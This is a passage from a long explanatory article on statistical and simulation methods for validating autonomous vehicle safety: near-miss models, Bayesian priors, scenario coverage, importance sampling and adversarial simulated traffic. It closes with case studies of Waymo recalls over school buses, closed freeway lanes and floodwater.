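
Near misses are even more common, and extreme value models use the closest of them to estimate how often a collision would happen. Testers might measure closeness by post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. A time of zero is a collision, and Seegert and colleagues cite one second as a typical threshold for a near miss.

Suppose a trial of 100,000 km contains 100 gaps shorter than one second, and that they fall short of one second by an average of 0.1 seconds. Suppose also that these shortfalls follow an exponential distribution, the simplest form such a model can take. The chance that one of these gaps shrinks to zero, which means a collision, is then e^(−1/0.1), or about 1 in 22,000. With one such gap every 1,000 km, this implies one collision per 22 million km.

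However, with only 100 near misses, the average could easily be off by 20 per cent. The model predicts a collision every 4 million km if the average is 0.12 seconds, and one every 270 million km if it is 0.08 seconds. Using a different curve could change the estimate further.

The method also assumes that collisions are extreme versions of the near misses in the data. This is plausible when a car misjudges gaps in traffic, but much less so when its perception fails. A detector may work normally in thousands of encounters, allowing the car to keep a comfortable distance, and then miss someone altogether. A trial could therefore contain no near misses that reveal this risk.

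#### Prior evidence

Bayesian methods combine the trial data with what the developer already believed about the failure rate, perhaps from simulation or track tests. Testers express that belief as a probability distribution, called a prior, and update it with the trial data. They can then calculate the probability that the failure rate is below the target, given the prior.

A simple prior has the same effect as extra crash-free kilometres. Suppose the target is one crash per 10 million km. The rule of three then requires 30 million km without a crash. If the prior is an exponential distribution with its mean at the target rate, it counts as 10 million of those kilometres, and the trial needs 20 million more. A reviewer can then ask whether the simulation and track tests justify counting 10 million km as already driven.

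A cautious prior allows for the chance that earlier tests missed something. For example, the team might assign a 90 per cent probability to a rate of one crash per 100 million km and 10 per cent to one per million km. After 3 million km without a crash, the probability of the higher rate falls to 0.6 per cent. A sceptic who started at 50 per cent would still give it about 5 per cent. The report should show both results, because a conclusion supported only by the developer's prior is weak.

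Priors also determine how much evidence cities can share. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, modelled 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. Each city's estimate put a weight of between 0.12 and 0.46 on that city's own record and the rest on the overall pattern. A standard vague prior produced estimates for new cities that ranged over several orders of magnitude, so Jang chose a tighter one. The tighter prior makes the estimates more useful to an insurer, but part of their precision comes from assuming that cities don't differ too much.

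#### Reliability growth

Reliability growth models estimate how quickly a failure rate falls as engineers correct faults. In a common version, the total number of failures after *n* kilometres is *a* × *n*ᵇ, and a value of *b* below one means the failure rate is falling. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, a fleet has 100 failures in its first 10,000 km and another 100 in the next 30,000 km. Over those 30,000 km, its current failure rate falls from 5 to 2.5 per 1,000 km.

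The model assumes that improvement follows a smooth curve and that conditions stay comparable. Jäger and colleagues tried it on Waymo's disengagements from 2019 to 2022, and it fitted poorly. Disengagements that Waymo attributed to software discrepancies rose and then fell markedly after about six months. Those attributed to perception showed no improvement over time, and their rate increased in vehicles that had driven more than about 18,000 miles. The researchers had no information about software versions, so they couldn't tell whether this came from new software, harder routes or something else. A forecast based on the software discrepancies would have been wrong for the perception disengagements.

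Changes in reporting can also look like improvements in safety. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that US automated vehicles had 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. But as Teoh and colleagues explain, the federal regulator stopped requiring reports of many trivial contacts in June 2025, so some of the fall may be due to that change rather than to better driving.

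### When old mileage counts towards a new version or city

Waymo combines all its software versions in its main comparison because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. It says it approves each new release through a separate safety process. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, and more than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. But if a version that drove the latest 20 million miles had twice the usual injury crash rate, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72 injury crashes per million miles. Reported separately, that version would have about 27 injury crashes instead of the expected 13.

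Mileage from an old version can count towards a new one if the developer can show that the change did not make driving worse in the conditions the claim covers. Suppose a car has driven 30 million km without an injury crash and engineers then retrain its detector. They run the old and new networks on 10,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians, and the new one detects everyone the old one did. By the rule of three, the new network could still fail in up to 3 of every 10,000 encounters where the old one succeeded.

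At one encounter every 50 km, that allows up to one new failure every 167,000 km. If one failure in ten led to an injury, the new version could have an injury crash every 1.7 million km, six times the rate that the old record allowed. A replay of this size can reveal a broad loss of performance, but it can't justify counting all 30 million km toward the new version. A developer might count half the old distance, but should choose that share before seeing the new results and explain the choice. If the new version changes the sensor layout or replaces a modular model with an end-to-end one, the share should be close to zero.

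Moving to a new city also raises the question of whether conditions match. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while its human benchmarks range from 1.95 to 6.71. These results are encouraging for expansion to another city with similar roads and weather. However, none of these cities has much snow and the comparison excludes motorways, so the record provides almost no evidence about driving on a motorway in a snowstorm. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also noted that the cars are restricted to urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Teoh and colleagues warn against applying their results to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

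### How a good average can hide a serious failure

A car can be much safer than human drivers overall and still fail every time it meets one particular situation. Suppose the situation arises once per million miles and one failure in ten injures someone. Waymo's injury crash rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall only from 82 to 80 per cent. Over 271 million miles, the fault would cause about 27 injury crashes.

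Breaking the results down by type of road user is useful only with enough data. In the IIHS study, the rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, although the overall crash rate was 68 per cent lower. The cyclist figure was based on three crashes, with an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's longer record has nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 predicted by its human benchmark. An early warning sign may therefore turn out to be chance, but the first 50 million miles didn't provide enough data to tell.

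Some failures don't cause a crash. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may delay treatment without hitting anything, so the failure doesn't appear in any of these rates. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) quotes safety advocates who call the company's data incomplete. To find such failures, testers need separate counts for each difficult situation, because more miles of ordinary driving would only make the average more precise.

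## Finding and covering rare situations

Testers need a list of difficult situations so they can count failures separately in each one. Part of the list comes from road logs, and engineers can add more from accident records and their knowledge of the sensors. Any such list is incomplete, so testers also have to estimate how much is missing.

### Known and unknown hazards

A camera network may fail to recognise a person in a carnival costume even when every part of the car is working. The car industry standard ISO 21448 covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It complements ISO 26262, which covers electrical and electronic faults. Teams that follow ISO 21448 sort scenarios into four groups. A scenario is a short stretch of driving, described by the road, the conditions and what each road user does.

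| Group | Example | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | The car ahead brakes gently on a dry road | Repeats the test after software changes |
| Known, hazardous | Low sun hides a red light from the camera | Changes the system or narrows the ODD, then measures the remaining risk |
| Unknown, hazardous | Something nobody has thought of makes the detector miss a cyclist | Searches for such conditions and limits their total risk statistically |
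| Unknown, not hazardous | An odd-looking vehicle that the software would handle correctly | Nothing specific, though searches will find some |

"Known" here means known to the development team. Any driver in Tempe would have known that people sometimes cross the road outside a crosswalk, but Uber's designers had not allowed for it.

The aim is to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. Searching turns unknown scenarios into known ones, and better design makes the known ones safe. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), teams must evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly, but can show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough only through statistical testing. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this residual risk, according to the review *Is Scenario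 Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023).

Reichenbächer and colleagues also point out that the size of a group reflects how many scenarios it contains, not how much risk they pose. Suppose a team knows of 1,000 rare hazardous scenarios that each cause one crash per billion kilometres, and a common one that causes one crash per million kilometres. Fixing 900 of the rare scenarios removes 90 per cent of the hazardous scenarios but only 45 per cent of the crashes, while fixing the common one removes half of the crashes.

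### From a road log to a test

Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, are developing a way to extract scenarios from the signals of customers' cars. In their example scenario, a car overtakes the recording vehicle, moves into its lane and slows down. The software labels every vehicle with one sideways action (such as changing lane) and one lengthways action (such as braking) at each moment. A pattern search can then find every case of "change lane, then brake".

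These labels don't show whether the manoeuvre was dangerous, because they leave out speeds and distances. The software therefore fits a fifth-degree polynomial, which has six coefficients, to each action. The area under the fitted speed curve has to equal the distance the vehicle covered, or small errors would add up until the simulated car was in the wrong place. Another program converts the result into OpenSCENARIO, a file format that simulators can run. A few coefficients also take far less storage and bandwidth than video, which matters when thousands of cars send data over a mobile network.

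The method has a serious limitation for testing perception. The recordings contain what the car's sensors reported, so if the software missed a pedestrian, the extracted scenario leaves out that pedestrian too.

The next step is to estimate how often each scenario occurs and how its parameters vary together. Drivers cut in with smaller gaps in slow traffic, so a tester who samples speed and gap independently will produce many cut-ins that hardly ever happen on real roads. Reichenbächer and colleagues say that how best to represent these correlations is an open research question.

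Triggering conditions such as spray are harder to count than manoeuvres, because someone has to choose a unit, a threshold and a way to measure them. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) mentions weather records and road maintenance reports as possible sources, but says that using them requires new kinds of statistics. ISO 21448 requires teams to consider whether the condition and the scenario are related. Suppose a car meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once per 1,000 km, and 1 per cent of driving is in fog. If the two are independent, the car meets a stopped vehicle in fog once every 100,000 km. But fog causes pile-ups, and if stopped vehicles are ten times as common in fog, the car meets one in fog every 10,000 km.

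Once testers know how often a condition occurs, they can stage it instead of waiting for it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a calculation from ISO 21448 that works like the one for the pedestrian detector's target. Testers measure the rate of a triggering condition and the chance of hazardous behaviour when it occurs, then multiply the two.

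Suppose cars met a vehicle half hidden by spray ten times in 50,000 km. With 97.5 per cent confidence, the true rate is at most 18.4 encounters per 50,000 km. If the car then passes 300 staged encounters on a track without a failure, its chance of failing in each encounter is below 1.23 per cent with the same confidence. Multiplying the two limits gives at most one such failure per 221,000 km. Each limit has up to a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 95 per cent. Showing this by road driving alone would take about 660,000 km without a failure. The track tests can't replace that driving if the staged spray is thinner than real spray.

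Testers can also tabulate driving conditions to find combinations that the logs lack. A combination may be missing because it is impossible (a car can hardly cut in on a single-lane road), because it is rare, or only because nobody drove where it occurs. In the last two cases, it needs testing. Simulation suits dangerous manoeuvres and large numbers of variations. *Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues, 2023) also describes hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect real sensors or control units to a simulated environment. A test track adds real light, water and reflections, but testers can stage only fairly simple traffic there.

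### What 100 per cent coverage means

Coverage is the share of a list that the tests or recordings include. Its meaning depends on the list.

| List | What testers count | What they could miss at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| ODD conditions | Listed types of weather, light and road with enough examples | Rain and low sun together, if the list has them only separately |
| Parameter combinations | Filled cells in a grid of, say, speed, gap and braking | A load falling off the lorry that cuts in |
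| Triggering conditions | Known weaknesses that testers have provoked | A weakness nobody has noticed |

Grids grow quickly as conditions are added, and eight conditions with four values each give 65,536 combinations. Testers often settle for covering every pair of values from different conditions. There are 448 such pairs, and each test covers 28 of them, so a few dozen tests can cover them all. Those tests could still miss a failure that needs three things together, such as low sun, a wet road and a white lorry.

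De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, tried several coverage measures on drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles as if it were the test car, and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as "cut-in". They then attached 18 tags for the type, position and movement of the vehicles around it. Their tag measure is

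coverage = Σ min(*n*, *N*) / (*n* × number of cells),

where each cell pairs a tag with a category, *N* is the number of scenarios in the cell and *n* is the number required.

Coverage was 100 per cent when each cell needed 10 examples (*n* = 10). With *n* = 100, the counts give 96.6 per cent, because nine of the 180 cells had fewer than 100 examples. The emptiest had only 12, in which the test car changed lane with a vehicle behind it in the next lane while another vehicle moved to the right. None of the 18 tags concerned weather, darkness, pedestrians or debris, so even the 100 per cent score doesn't measure how well the data covered them.

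The researchers also found that about 75 per cent of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario. Adding a category for "no vehicle ahead" would have raised this share to 100 per cent without any more driving. As they note, two categories, "motorway" and "not a motorway", would also give 100 per cent, and false detections of scenarios can raise the share too.

De Gelder and colleagues build on an earlier proposal that a coverage measure should be a percentage and that 100 per cent should be achievable in practice. This makes the measure useful for planning tests but requires a finite list of situations. Grouping similar recordings by computer doesn't remove this limitation, because the groups can only reflect features that someone chose to measure. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) makes this point about the clustering studies it reviews.

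### Estimating what the list leaves out

A statistical method from the Second World War gives a rough idea of how much is missing. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while working on the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. Suppose a trial has logged 400 triggering events, and 60 of them are of a type seen only once. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ *f*₁ / *n* = 60 / 400 = 15%,

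where *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *n* is the number of events. Any one of those 60 events would have been new to the team if it had come last, which is why their share predicts how often new types will appear. If the 400 events came from 100,000 km of driving, the cars would meet a new type about every 1,700 km.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the method's worst-case average squared error as about 0.62/*n* for *n* independent events. With 400 events, the typical error is at most about 4 percentage points. But a road trial can violate the method's assumptions in several ways.

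**Events come in clusters.** Twenty events caused by one field fire in an afternoon are not independent draws. Suppose the 400 events come from 300 separate episodes, and 72 types occurred in only one episode. Counting episodes instead of events raises the estimate from 15 to 24 per cent.

An estimate from summer driving in one city does not apply to winter driving or to other cities. Retraining the network changes which conditions it handles poorly.

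**Sorting events into types takes judgement.** One engineer may count steam, smoke and dust as three types and another as one. If a reviewer merges 30 of the 60 single events into types already on the list, the estimate falls to 7.5 per cent, although nothing has changed on the road.

**The log is incomplete.** The estimate covers only the kinds of event that the trial can notice, which excludes many missed objects.

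The estimate also measures only the share of events that are of new types, not the harm they cause. New types could make up 15 per cent of events and cause most of the injuries, or none of them. The estimate doesn't apply to any particular unseen type either. If none of the 400 events involved an overturned lorry, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75 per cent of events for that type. If a team wants 95 per cent confidence that the limits for 20 such types all hold at once, the correction in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* raises each limit to 1.5 per cent.

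One example of a type is rarely enough to test a fix. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the method to conditions that appear too few times in a dataset. In the classical version, the estimated chance that the next event belongs to a type seen exactly once is 2*f*₂/*n*, where *f*₂ is the number of types seen twice. With 25 such types, the estimate is 12.5 per cent. Together with the 15 per cent for new types, this means the team has at most one example to learn from for more than a quarter of future events.

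More driving may reduce these shares only slowly. If the number of types grows with the square root of the number of events, cutting the share of new types from 15 to 1.5 per cent takes a hundred times as many events, or 40,000. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with such a long tail of rare conditions, finding enough of the unknown hazards before release may cost too much, even if all the evidence on known hazards is good.

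Statistics can suggest where to look for unlisted triggering conditions. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) takes a higher than expected number of unlikely errors in one kind of scene as a sign of such a condition. If a model predicts 20 large errors in 2,000 scenes under bridges and testers find 60, they should examine those scenes. The cause may be an unlisted condition, such as a sudden change of light, or it may be bad labels or a poor model.

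### Making rare events common in a test

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations common in a test and then corrects the result for how rare they really are. Testers draw *N* scenarios *x* from a test distribution *q* instead of the natural distribution *p*, and estimate the crash rate as

crash rate ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ *I*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*).

*I*(*x*) is 1 if the car crashes in that scenario and 0 otherwise. The ratio *p*/*q* is the scenario's weight.

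Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is a violent cut-in, and testers raise that to one in two in simulation. In 1,000 encounters, the car meets about 500 violent cut-ins and crashes in 25. Testers weight each crash by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 25 × 0.0002/1,000, or one crash per 200,000 encounters. Under natural conditions, they would need about five million encounters to see 25 crashes.

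The estimate is correct on average only if *q* gives some chance to every scenario in which the car could crash. It can also be far off when the testers misjudge what is dangerous. In the example, an ordinary encounter has a weight of about two, so a crash in one of these would make the estimate 400 times as high. If such crashes happen but the short test contains none, the estimate will look precise but be much too low.

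Choosing test routes with many roadworks applies the same idea on real roads and needs the same correction. Betschinske and colleagues rate this approach poorly for validity and readiness, although they describe their ratings as subjective. One difficulty is that testers must know how common each condition is on both the chosen routes and ordinary ones to calculate the weights.

### Traffic trained to expose failures

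With many vehicles, nobody can choose *q* by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose it. The simulated vehicles normally drove as in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the network could make one of them cut in, brake or otherwise obstruct the car under test.

The network learned by reinforcement, trying manoeuvres and receiving a reward that depended on the result. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because crashes are so rare that almost all the data came from moments with no danger. The researchers therefore removed those moments and joined up the rest. In one experiment, this discarded 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The reward favoured a precise estimate of the crash rate over causing as many crashes as possible.

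They then counted how many tests it took until the margin of error was 30 per cent of the estimated crash rate.

| Test | Tests with natural traffic | Tests with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
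| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the simulated two-lane motorway, crashes per test rose by a factor of about 20,000. The weighted results still matched natural traffic for crash type, impact speed and near misses, within the precision of the test, which is good evidence that the correction worked. The comparison also showed that another training method, in which the network learned only from the traffic it was currently producing, underestimated the crash rate.

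In the track tests, a Lincoln saloon running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles on a motorway track and an urban one. The figure of 25 million tests in natural traffic must be a calculation, because no one drove that many for comparison. An estimate from 156 tests also depends heavily on a few crashes and their weights.

The "natural traffic" was a simulation based on recorded driving. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they agree on average with that simulation. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, both methods will be wrong in the same way. The study varied only road layout and the movement of other vehicles, not weather. The other vehicles were virtual, so the car's lidar could not detect them. The study is therefore strong evidence about a way to test planning, but it provides very weak evidence about perception.

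Later work has tried to make the search more efficient and to use its results for training. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adjusts the simulated traffic to the vehicle under test, since a manoeuvre that makes one planner fail may be harmless to another. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes continuous measures of danger, so that a learning program gets feedback even when no vehicle crashes.

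University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training a car on near misses as well as crashes improved its safety performance by 90 per cent at the university's test facility. In simulated tests, near misses were about a thousand times as common as crashes, and they include examples of the car avoiding a crash. The university does not give the crash rates behind the 90 per cent, so it's hard to say how safe the car became. The research leader, Henry Liu, describes a "seesaw problem", in which training on one failure later produces another, unexpected one. Testers should therefore keep some scenarios out of the training data and run them again after every fix.

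### Generated scenes and world models

To test perception, a simulator has to produce sensor data as well as traffic. Conventional simulators calculate images from programmed shapes, materials and lights. A learned world model is instead trained on recorded driving to predict the next images from earlier ones and the car's actions. A developer might give it a recording of an empty street and ask for the same street with snow and a fallen tree.

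NVIDIA, which sells computing systems to carmakers, offers its Omniverse and Cosmos platforms for simulating worlds and generating synthetic test data. The supplier's description of their intended use is not evidence that a detector makes the same mistakes in generated scenes as on the road.

World models can generate rare situations, such as a fallen tree, without anyone having to build each one by hand. However, a model trained on few examples of fallen trees may generate one that looks convincing to a person but has the wrong lidar reflections. A generated pedestrian may also fade out of the scene for half a second. If the detector then drops her from the object list, it has reported the images correctly, even though the test would count a miss. Testers therefore need to check the ground-truth object positions in generated scenes as carefully as in recorded ones.

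### Checking a simulation against the road

The basic check is to recreate recorded drives in the simulator, run the same software version and compare the results at several points.

| Comparison | Example |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | Number of lidar points on a pedestrian at 20, 40 and 80 metres |
| Perception output | Distance at first detection, and length of gaps in the object list |
| Driving | When the car starts to brake, and how close it comes to the pedestrian |
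| Traffic | How often other drivers cut in, and with what gap |

Testers should tune the simulator on some drives and check it on drives from different places and days. Otherwise they only show that it can reproduce the recordings it was tuned to fit.

Testers should compare simulated and road results case by case, then separately for each condition, because the same average can come from different errors. Suppose a detector misses 12 of 200 pedestrians at 40 metres on the road, and also misses 12 of the 200 in the recreated scenes. If only two of the missed pedestrians are the same, the detector probably fails in simulation for different reasons than it does on the road. Fixing the other ten simulated misses might not improve the real car at all.

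A successful check of a simulator against road recordings applies only to conditions similar to those recorded. A simulator that matches recordings made in light rain may be inaccurate in snow. Testers need simulation most for rare situations, where they have the least road data to check it against. They can get some of the missing data from staged track tests, for example by parking a van behind artificial spray at several distances and recreating each run in the simulator. Approval authorities have their own requirements for such checks.

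Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including long virtual drives. They rate virtual drives well for how clearly testers can calculate the reduction in road testing, but poorly for readiness and for requiring access to the system's internal workings. They conclude that none of the ten can fully replace road testing. This conclusion runs against the interest of their funder, a supplier of driver assistance systems that would benefit from less road testing.

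#### Why perception errors are hard to simulate

A simulator can directly supply the positions and speeds a planner needs, but a detector responds to details of the image or lidar data that people may not notice, such as sensor noise or the edge of a reflection. Simulated images can therefore make detection too easy, because they are cleaner than real ones, or too hard, because they contain patterns that were absent from the detector's training data.

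Many teams skip simulated images and instead add errors to a correct object list. This is fast, but the errors must span consecutive frames, as real misses do, rather than appear in random single frames. The errors must also depend on the scene. If low sun causes both missed pedestrians and late braking by other drivers, a simulator that treats the two as independent will understate how often they coincide.

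A better method is to copy whole sequences of errors from road recordings, along with the light, distance and traffic in which they occurred. Testers can insert a recorded two-second gap in detection into hundreds of simulated crossings to find the speeds at which the car would hit someone. They can then repeat the worst cases on a track with a dummy pedestrian and real sensors. This method can reproduce only errors that were recorded during the trial.

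## Checking that a fix worked after release

Failures in a running driverless service reveal situations that earlier validation missed, and each fix must also be validated. Part of this work is public in the United States, where a company that finds a safety defect must file a recall report with NHTSA describing the defect, how it was discovered and the remedy. A robotaxi recall usually means new software, which the cars may already have when the company files.

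Investigators need to find out whether the car failed to detect an object, misclassified it, or recognised it and then did the wrong thing. For example, a better detector won't stop a car from driving between traffic cones that it already detects.

### Stopped school buses

US state laws generally require drivers to stop while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then drove on before the arm retracted. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of the defect it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

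Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car on. By this account, the car had detected the bus but responded wrongly. A test of bus detection would have shown no fault, and neither would a test of the priority feature with the older software.

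In October, Waymo's engineers found out why its cars were passing school buses more often. The company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

This explanation may not cover every case. Atlanta's public schools had reported six violations since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The August release can't have caused any that came before it. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by late November, according to an NHTSA official's email to Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). That makes 25 in the two cities, about twice the number of citations that Waymo linked to the defect. Some violations may never have led to a citation, so the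 difference doesn't prove there was a second fault.

GearCrushers, a motoring site, reports that Waymo first gave a different explanation, saying that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible to the car's sensors in the 22 September incident that prompted NHTSA's investigation. If so, the car had missed the signals, and changing its priorities would not have helped. The public record doesn't reconcile the two accounts.

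#### Violations after the update

Austin recorded further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board examined the January case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

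The software had detected the bus and kept the car waiting, so the November correction may have worked as intended. The human assistant, whose job was to resolve the software's uncertainty, made the error. The NTSB did not explain in its preliminary account why the assistant gave that answer. Audacy reports that the board is also investigating a Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March.

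In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

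"Most" is hard to interpret because NHTSA has kept the numbers confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and there have been about 35 school weeks since. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks and 30 in the 35, the weekly rate would have fallen by 61 per cent, and the rate per school bus encounter would have fallen further if the fleet had grown. This would be consistent with a correction that removed one cause and left others. NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents in its query, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

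### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to identify closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

Waymo explained both sets of events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo said the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the closure signs, which could mean that the software missed the signs or misread them. It attributed the Bay Area events to the software putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The report doesn't give the cause for each of the seven cars, so readers can't tell how many detected the closure and drove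 in anyway.

The remedy addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave these zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and made more remote assistance available. It began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving nine days later.

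More failures followed in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that Waymo's later filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Three more happened on 9 November, after new restrictions. On 11 November, the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" to the public from repeated entries into active construction zones. It also cited a car's attempt to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

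Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too. On 19 November it filed a second closed-lane recall but was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo said the incidents happened in unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries. It is unclear from that description whether the cars missed the closures or recognised them and drove in.

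The DMV cited three cars that entered a closure near Burlingame, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates those entries to 5 November. If these are the three incidents that Waymo lists under 9 November, one of the dates is wrong. The difference matters because an entry on 5 November might be evidence against only the June software, while one on 9 November is also evidence against the restrictions that followed.

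The eleven incidents show that the June remedy did not solve the problem, but telling whether it helped would require a count of the closures the cars encountered.

The other recall filed on 19 November concerned hand signals. In May, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when a police officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from view, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. A test with an officer in plain view would not reveal this fault, because the car followed the instruction until it lost sight of the officer. Testers would have to hide the officer for one second, five seconds and longer, and check that the car waits each time.

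### Floodwater and smoke

Waymo issued a recall over flooded roads after a single event on 20 April 2026. An empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away. It is unclear from the filing whether the car responded wrongly because the software underestimated the depth or because it treated slowing down as sufficient for deep water.

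Waymo restricted the ODD the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. NHTSA (2026) recorded this as an interim measure, marked the final remedy "Not Supplied" and required an amended report. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. Those streets may have been slower ones that the April restriction didn't cover, or the restriction may have missed some floods.

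Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also issued a recall in 2026 over heavy smoke. Smoke can hide a stopped fire engine from cameras, or reflect enough laser light to appear in the object list as something solid. A car may also identify the smoke correctly but drive into it too fast. Engineers could tell from the car's logs which of these happened, and testers could then repeat the drive on a track with artificial smoke of different densities and a dummy vehicle behind it.

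### How to validate a fix

Engineers first try to reproduce the failure by running the faulty software on the sensor data recorded before the event. If the simulated car waits for the school bus when the real one drove on, the replay is missing something that contributed to the failure, so a corrected version that also waits would not show that the fix worked. Engineers could also run the release from before August 2025. If the older version waits and the August version drives on, they can look for the cause among the changes between the two.

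Next, they vary the scene, because a correction may work only for the recorded case. The bus could approach from ahead, stand partly behind a lorry or turn on its lights before extending its arm. Waymo did some tests like this in Austin in early December, when it brought two cars to a car park and the school district provided seven buses from different manufacturers. The session lasted four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

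Seven buses, four directions of approach, three signal states and two distances make 168 combinations. Two cars would have less than three minutes for each combination. The car park also lacked the traffic of the five-lane street where the January violation happened. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed the session. Waymo described the session as data collection on light patterns and conditions, so it may not have been meant as a final test. The variants should also include a wrong or late answer from a remote assistant, since the car's own software is only part of the service.

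#### Checking for regressions

A regression is a new fault in something that worked before a change. The school bus defect was a regression, because a change to prediction disrupted an existing priority feature. Correcting it could make the car too ready to wait, so that it might block an ambulance or stay behind an unattended parked school bus. On freeways, a car that gives more weight to avoiding cones might give too little weight to avoiding a stopped vehicle.

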